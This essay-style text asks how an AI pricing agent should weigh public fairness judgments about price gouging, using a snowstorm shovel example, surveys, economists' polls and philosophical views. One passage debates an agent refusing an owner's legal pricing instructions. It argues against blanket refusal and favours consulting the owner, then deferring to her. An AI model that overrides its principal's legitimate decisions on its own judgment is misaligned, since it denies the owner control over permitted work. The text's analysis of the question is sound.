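*R* is the effect of moving money from buyers to sellers, which is negative when money matters more to the buyers. *E* measures how strongly supply and demand respond to the price, and *G* is what buyers gain from trading at the market price. The condition is most likely to hold when supply can't increase, sellers are richer than buyers, the price is far above cost and poorer people need the good. These could all be true of hand sanitiser at the start of a pandemic. They are seldom all true of groceries in normal times, so the condition doesn't support the majority who objected to the more expensive Red Delicious apples.

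A low price for everybody is also an inefficient way to help the poor, because in the second case half the cheap shovels go to well-off buyers. Kominers and Dworczak think it is usually better to combine a cheap, rationed option with one at the market price. The shop could sell some shovels at $15 by lottery and the rest at $20.

The example so far assumes a fixed supply of ten shovels, which is correct on the night of the storm because no price can bring in more before morning. By the next day, somebody could buy shovels for $15 in a town without snow and drive them over at a cost of $2 each. Nobody would do this if the price had to stay at $15, but dual entitlement doesn't require that. If the shop fetched the shovels itself, its cost would rise from $10 to $17 and its price ceiling from $15 to $22.

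The larger effect on supply comes before the storm, when the shop decides how many shovels to stock. *Price Gouging, Ethics, Markets, and the Corrupting Influence of Econ 101* compares a hardware shop that charges $15 normally and $20 in the snow with one that never changes its price, and argues that the second will stock fewer shovels. Suppose an extra shovel costs the shop $10 and can be sold for $8 in spring if no storm comes. With a 20 percent chance of a storm, stocking it loses 60 cents on average if the storm price is $15 and earns 40 cents if it is $20. So the fixed price may be one reason the shop has only ten shovels. In this example, the pricing policy changes the decision only if the chance of a storm is between about 17 and 29 percent. Above that range both shops will stock the extra shovel, and below it neither will.

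The people who judged the shovel price were told none of this, so they couldn't have weighed the shortage, though they may still have been right. In the Dutch survey, telling people that the umbrellas were nearly sold out made little difference to their judgments.

### What philosophers and economists say about price gouging

Zwolinski (2008), in *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, argues that the usual moral condemnation of price gouging is largely mistaken. The paper rejects the common beliefs that laws against it are justified, that it is wrong even where it is legal, and that it shows bad character. One argument, as *Is price gouging good* (2019) summarises it, is that high prices draw in new sellers, such as people who drive cheap ice to a disaster area, and encourage buyers to take no more than they need. Zwolinski also argues that people pay more for a generator after a disaster because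 they need it more, so a low price may leave the most urgent needs unmet.

Only the first of the two shovel cases supports this last argument. Kominers and Dworczak call the argument incomplete because what people will pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they need the good.

Snyder (2009), in *What's the Matter with Price Gouging?*, accepts that higher prices have economic benefits but objects that price gouging fails to respect people because it undercuts fair access to essential goods. In *Efficiency, Equity, and Price Gouging* (2009), a reply to Zwolinski, Snyder argues that an efficient supply matters only as a means to that access.

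They also disagree about the "non-worseness claim" that if a seller may refuse to trade at all, a trade both sides want can't be morally worse than refusing. The claim is persuasive in the case of a driver who could have stayed at home instead of bringing ice, but less so in the case of a town's only pharmacy, which arguably must not refuse to sell medicine in an emergency.

Snyder's argument is a good reason to limit the price of essentials, but it doesn't show that public opinion is right. Most people also objected to higher prices for apples and restaurant tables, which nobody needs. And they accepted a landlord's passing on his costs to a tenant on a fixed income who would have to move. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that the public's rules "do not reflect distributional concerns". An agent designed to protect access for the poor would sometimes have to be stricter than the public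 and sometimes more lenient.

Most economists oppose laws against price gouging. In 2012 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of prominent American economists about a Connecticut bill to ban "unconscionably excessive" prices in severe weather. According to *In 2012, most economists polled were against a Connecticut anti-price gouging law* (2024), 51 percent disagreed with passing it and 8 percent agreed. Richard Thaler, a panellist and co-author of the 1986 surveys, thought the law unnecessary because big firms keep their prices steady anyway, and harmful if it covered people who bring in supplies by truck. Angus Deaton commented that in such short emergencies distribution matters more than efficiency.

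When the Kent A. Clark Center later asked economists about a similar ban for companies with revenues over $1 billion, 65 percent disagreed and 5 percent agreed. Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* put the same statement to 100 members of the public. Among those who took a side, 80 percent of the public supported the ban, compared with 7 percent of the economists. Only 40 of the 100 took a side, so the figure for the public is rough.

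Economists take a different view of some essentials. On another Clark Center question, 51 percent agreed that using prices to allocate surgical masks harms the public good, and 14 percent disagreed. They split evenly on whether laws against high prices for essential goods in a crisis would raise welfare, with a third uncertain.

These polls are good evidence about a law's likely effects but weaker evidence about what a shop ought to do, because economists have no special expertise in how much a poor buyer's loss should count against a rich buyer's gain. Still, an agent's designer should take expert opinion seriously where the public's judgment rests on a mistaken prediction, for example that a price cap will let everyone buy a cheap shovel.

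### What the agent owes its principal

The agent works for the shop's owner, who wants profit within the law. In the best-known defence of that aim, a 1970 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that a manager who holds prices down for a social purpose is spending other people's money. But he also thought that firms should follow the basic rules of society, including those "embodied in ethical custom". If shops in the area have never raised their prices during storms, then even on Friedman's view the agent may have to do the same. A survey alone can't show that such a custom exists, because it measures what people think of a practice, not whether firms follow it.

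The philosopher Joseph Heath defends a stricter standard, the market failures approach. On this view, societies let firms pursue profit because competition usually turns that pursuit into efficient production. A firm therefore shouldn't profit in ways that undermine that efficiency, such as using monopoly power, exploiting customers' ignorance or imposing costs on outsiders, even where the law allows it. The table applies the three standards to cases from earlier sections.

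| Action | Profit within the law | Market failures approach | Dual entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging $20 for shovels after a storm, with no emergency declared | Allowed | Allowed if a competitive market would reach that price | Forbidden |
| Raising a rent because the tenant has taken a job nearby | Usually allowed | Probably forbidden, since the cost of moving gives the landlord power | Forbidden |
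| Agreeing with rivals never to sell water below $2.15, when it usually sells for $2.25 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Keeping the savings when costs fall | Allowed | Allowed if rivals are free to undercut | Allowed |

The advantage of the market failures approach over the surveys is that it gives a reason for each verdict, which an agent can apply to cases nobody has surveyed. It also rules out the cartel that a price ceiling would allow. But its standard is efficiency, so it doesn't cover the poorer buyers in the second shovel case. In *Price Gouging and Market Failure*, Zwolinski objects to a related argument, holding that even if disasters cause market failures, it doesn't follow that price gouging is wrong or that the law should restrict it.

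A third possibility is that the agent refuses instructions the public considers unfair. Gabriel argues that AI systems should not simply follow instructions, and that human direction should operate within a widely endorsed moral framework. That is easy to accept if an owner tells her agent to lie about a wholesale price, but harder if she tells it to charge $20 for a shovel, which is legal, honest and, in some circumstances, better for the buyers.

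Steingrüber and Baum argue that an assistant that won't help its user buy meat isn't coercive if the user can easily buy the meat some other way, but it may be if everyone has to shop through that assistant. Likewise, a shop owner whose agent refuses to charge $20 can write a new price tag herself or choose another agent. If a few developers supplied nearly all pricing agents and all those agents refused, the developers would in effect be imposing a price law without a vote by any legislature.

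*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that where an AI system has little effect on outsiders, each person can use one that follows their own goals. An agent that sets a firm's prices doesn't meet this condition, because customers pay those prices. So the firm's owner can't decide every pricing question alone, but customers' disapproval isn't enough to overrule her.

It therefore matters whether the owner has made a decision. When her instructions don't cover the storm, the agent has to guess what she would want, and many owners would not want to do something that four in five people call unfair. The agent should keep the price at $15, tell her the shovels would sell for $20, and let her choose. Waiting for her reply costs at most $5 for each shovel sold in the meantime. If she chooses $20, the agent should charge it unless there is a further objection, such as deception or danger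 to someone who can't get an essential good.

### Counting only considered judgments

Many objections to public judgments are objections to quick judgments. The people surveyed answered by telephone, knew little about costs and heard only one wording of each case. A natural compromise is to defer only to considered judgments, meaning judgments that people would keep after learning the facts, hearing objections and having time to think.

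Rawls called the method for reaching such judgments reflective equilibrium. *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes people adjusting their judgments about cases, their general principles and their background theories until these fit together, with all of them open to revision.

Someone might first judge the $20 shovel unfair and explain this by the principle that sellers shouldn't raise prices in a shortage. She then notices that she doesn't mind the auction of a scarce doll when the money goes to UNICEF, so she revises the principle to say that sellers shouldn't keep the extra profit from a shortage. Next she learns that at $15 half the people with urgent needs may go home without a shovel. She might now accept $20 if the shop gives the extra $5 to charity, an option she wouldn't have considered at the start.

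Different people can reason this way and reach different conclusions. She might instead decide that poorer buyers matter most and prefer a lottery at $15. *Justice After Identity* warns that a single moderate answer from an AI system can hide several groups with incompatible values. It also suggests that language models can help by finding inconsistent judgments and producing counterexamples, although a model's fluent arguments don't prove that its moral judgment is reliable.

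Deliberative polls apply a similar idea to a population. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts from both sides, and then survey them again. Nobody appears to have held one on fair pricing. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) studied how people decide who should receive a donated kidney, and found that discussion brought out parts of their moral reasoning that surveys often miss. It suggests combining such discussions with citizens' assemblies.

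The best evidence on pricing comes from an experiment that gave some respondents economic arguments but no chance to discuss them. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022), in *Is the Price Right?*, surveyed 7,612 Americans and Canadians about a sudden rise in demand for one of four products, such as hand sanitiser or treadmills. Each respondent compared a scenario in which the company raised its price with one in which the authorities capped it. Some also read that higher prices could attract new suppliers or bring in stock from elsewhere, and that a cap would prevent this.

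Acceptance of the unregulated price was 20.7 percent without that information and 43.5 percent with it. Opinions also became less polarised. Saying that higher costs had contributed to the price rise increased acceptance by only 4.7 points. Seven months later, Elias and colleagues invited the same people back, and 38 percent took part. Those who had first seen a scenario without the economic arguments now saw it with them, and their opinions shifted in a similar way.

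The answers seem to have been sincere. In the second survey, respondents could earn an extra dollar by letting the researchers donate a dollar to a group that campaigns against price controls. Those who favoured controls were 25 percent more likely to turn down the offer.

So a sizeable part of the public's opposition depends on people not having thought about supply. But most people still didn't accept the unregulated price after reading the arguments, so ignorance of economics can't be the whole explanation. The text was also one-sided, because it described what a price cap might prevent but didn't mention that poorer buyers might go without if prices rose. A balanced briefing might move opinion less.

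Evidence on economics teaching is weaker. Economics students were more tolerant in the six-country flower survey, but this may only be because people who already like markets choose the subject. Economics Observatory found that, on average across ten topics, members of the public who rated their own economic knowledge highly were no closer to the experts' views than everyone else.

Learning economics doesn't always improve a judgment either. A respondent who learns that high prices bring in more supplies might approve of the $20 shovel for that reason, even though no more shovels can arrive before morning. The briefing has to describe the specific case, including how many shovels there are, what they cost, whether more could come and who would go without.

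Careful thought doesn't remove framing effects, so an agent's limits should rest only on verdicts that people reach under more than one fair description, after a balanced briefing. The verdict on the tenant with a new job has a good chance of meeting this standard, because it was nearly unanimous and no shortage of housing could excuse the landlord.

The shovel price is hard to predict. If objections fell by the 23 points that Elias and colleagues found, from 82 to 59 percent, the agent would still have to charge $15 under a threshold of half, but could charge $20 under a threshold of two thirds. A firm that only wants to know whether customers will be angry should keep using the quick answers, because customers buying a shovel haven't read the briefing.
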